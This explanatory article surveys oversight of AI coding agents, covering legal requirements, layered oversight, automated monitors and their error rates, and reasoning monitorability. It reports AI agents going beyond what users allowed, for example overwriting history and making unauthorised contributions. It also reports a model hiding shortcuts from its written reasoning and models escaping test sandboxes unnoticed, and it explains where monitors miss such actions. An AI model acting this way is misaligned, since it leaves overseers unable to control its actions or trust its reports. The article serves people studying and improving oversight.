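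A weakness of most current arrangements is that the person using an agent to finish work sooner also has to decide when to slow it down. One of the developers Salerno and colleagues interviewed complained that constant approval "defeats the point of being faster". A separate reviewer would not have this conflict, but would know less about what the user wanted.

Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that planting errors and recording how long people spend on each request amount to workplace surveillance. Employers might use the results to judge staff, who would then learn to do well on the measure. They also report early evidence that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. They have proposed plausible remedies but have not yet tested a complete system.

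### What the law asks, and who could do it

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce risks that technical safeguards can't remove. According to Mitchell and colleagues' summary, overseers must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output and stay alert to automation bias. They must also be able to intervene, and to disregard, override or reverse what the system has done.

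People who are able to do these things won't necessarily do them. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command, but they refused only about one in seven of the dangerous ones. Mitchell and colleagues complain that such rules barely address whether an overseer can realistically meet them at every decision. A company could satisfy the wording by giving a tired employee a stop button, unless a regulator also asked how many planted errors the employee had caught.

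A single overseer also doesn't have to do everything. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers, each with its own information and powers. In a company that uses coding agents, they might work like this:

| Layer | What the overseer watches | What the overseer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | What one agent is doing now | Stop, modify or override a single action |
| Systemic | Patterns across thousands of actions | Retrain the agent, rewrite its limits or redesign the task |
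| Compliance | Whether the agents' use meets laws and contracts | Require the company to change how it uses them |

An engineer in the systemic layer might notice that agents often delete temporary files that other teams need, even if no single deletion would look alarming to the person who approved it. The engineer can take a week to investigate, so the agents' speed matters less. However, the systemic layer usually prevents only the next failure, and it depends on records from the real-time layer.

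Gaube and colleagues haven't tested whether companies that use their framework have fewer accidents. They accept that people may sometimes be unable to provide oversight, and warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control. If people can't check actions in real time, the framework helps only if something else can.

### How an automated monitor works

When people don't monitor an AI agent themselves, another AI model usually does. According to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the monitor may review the agent's actions, its written reasoning, or both. It then rates how suspicious they are, and can block the action or pass the case to a person.

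Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code first uses simple rules to allow actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file. An AI model then checks each remaining action against the user's instructions and a list of dangerous kinds of action, and quickly allows or flags it. If the action is flagged, the same model checks it again, this time reasoning at length. The monitor doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action.

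| Stage | Harmless actions blocked | Real dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick check, then a second look | 0.4% | 17% |

Anthropic measured the figures in the first column on 10,000 real actions by its employees. The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also lets more dangerous actions through. At the earlier base rate of 10 real problems in 10,000 actions, the full system would catch about 8 of the 10 problems and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one alert in six would be real. The quick check alone would raise about 850 false alarms.

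The 17% comes from only 52 actions in which the agent tried to help but went further than the user wanted, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" a piece of work may not have agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

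The user still has relevant information that the monitor lacks, because they know what they meant. Anthropic says the monitor does not replace careful human review of high-stakes work. Its testers' poor result is consistent with this, because it shows what people do when they approve requests routinely.

When the monitor blocks an action, it first sends the agent an instruction to find a safer way. It involves the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent try again without interrupting the user, so the low share of real alerts is easier to tolerate than on a hospital ward.

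OpenAI also monitors its own internal agents. In March 2026 its system reviewed their actions and reasoning after each session and sent suspicious cases to people, according to Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct*. A monitor that works only after a session can't prevent harm during it. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published in October, describes a system meant to let people intervene before an incident escalates. It has four automated layers:

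1. Activation probes look for warning signs in the model's internal activity.
2. A second model reviews the agent's behaviour.
3. An investigative agent looks into suspicious cases.
4. A further automated investigation follows.

People then respond to the few serious cases that the earlier layers have flagged. This work suits them better than approving commands, but they depend on those layers for the selection of cases and can't tell from the alerts what the layers have missed.

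A random audit would not easily reveal the dangerous actions a monitor misses. If 10 in every 10,000 actions are dangerous and the monitor catches 83% of them, about one in 5,900 of the actions it allows is dangerous. An auditor who read 1,000 allowed actions at random would have only about a 16% chance of finding a dangerous one. OpenAI audits current traffic, but it also tests its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and has people try to defeat them. Tests on known cases can measure the share of dangerous actions a monitor catches with far less reading, though those cases may not resemble the next real failure.

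### Can monitors rely on what an agent writes?

A monitor that checks only an agent's actions may detect too late what the agent is trying to do. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can check that reasoning for signs of bad intentions. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) called this kind of monitoring promising but fragile, and recommended that developers consider how their training choices might affect it.

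Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published in October 2026, reports that Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to a model's written reasoning during one training run. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. The fall in discussed shortcuts therefore didn't mean that the model took fewer.

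The ward that published its number of falls had a similar problem. Training favours whatever avoids the penalty, and a model can avoid it equally well by writing less about shortcuts or by taking fewer, so this can happen without any intent to deceive. Google gives this run as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still use the reasoning to find a problem, but they have to be careful how they train the model afterwards.

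Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. Taylor and colleagues, who wrote the technical report, say some of these properties are weakening faster than they expected.

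Without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. These times estimate the problems' difficulty, not how long the models took. Some of these figures appear in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). A model that can do this much without writing can also leave more of an important decision out of its written reasoning.

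Recent models were also better at leaving out particular information when researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the results don't show how often models hide information in normal use.

In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can do. The monitor saw the models' actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

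The model refused to try to escape in 64% of its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of the runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. AISI tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards switched off. The result shows the risk of weak sandboxes and of monitors that see only actions, but it provides little evidence of how often the released model would try to escape.

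AI agents can evade monitors, and the risk is greater when a company relies on only one kind of evidence. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when an agent's reasoning is the main clue. Monitoring actions could catch an agent that hides its intentions, and monitoring reasoning could catch one whose actions look harmless. AISI still considers monitoring useful but sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

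### Which steps can people still perform?

The first step of oversight is making information available. Machines already do most of this, because only they can record everything an agent does. People can still decide what the record should contain. For example, a log that lists the files an agent deleted would help a reviewer more than one that lists only its commands.

At the second step, detection, people can't check every action of a busy agent, but they sometimes catch what other safeguards miss. During AISI's own testing in 2026, a human reviewer caught a contribution that an agent had made without permission. AISI warned against relying on people to catch such things, and the experience of Anthropic's testers supports that warning. People can more realistically detect problems in the systemic layer, where they can look for patterns over weeks and plant errors to measure what the monitors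 miss.

People are better suited to the third step, interpretation, when the meaning of an action depends on what they wanted. If an agent isn't sure whether "clean up" includes deleting old work, it can ask the user, who can answer in a few seconds without understanding the code. The same user may not be able to judge whether the code itself is safe, and would then need an expert or a good automated check.

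The fourth step, deciding what an agent may do, is the easiest for people to take before the agent starts. They can reject a plan, keep the agent away from customers' data, or refuse to use an agent for a job. Yan's experiment suggests that many users need help turning their wishes into workable rules, and a team of specialists might write better rules for everyone.

People can also intervene, but often too slowly to stop a single harmful action, so an automated block has to come first. A person can then shut the agent down, restore files or change its limits. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed found that an agent rarely recovered when they corrected it halfway through, so they stopped it and started again. Restarting works only if the agent hasn't yet done anything irreversible.

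Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to systems that customers are using. A reviewer who is asked to check five such changes a day has time to find out what each one would do.
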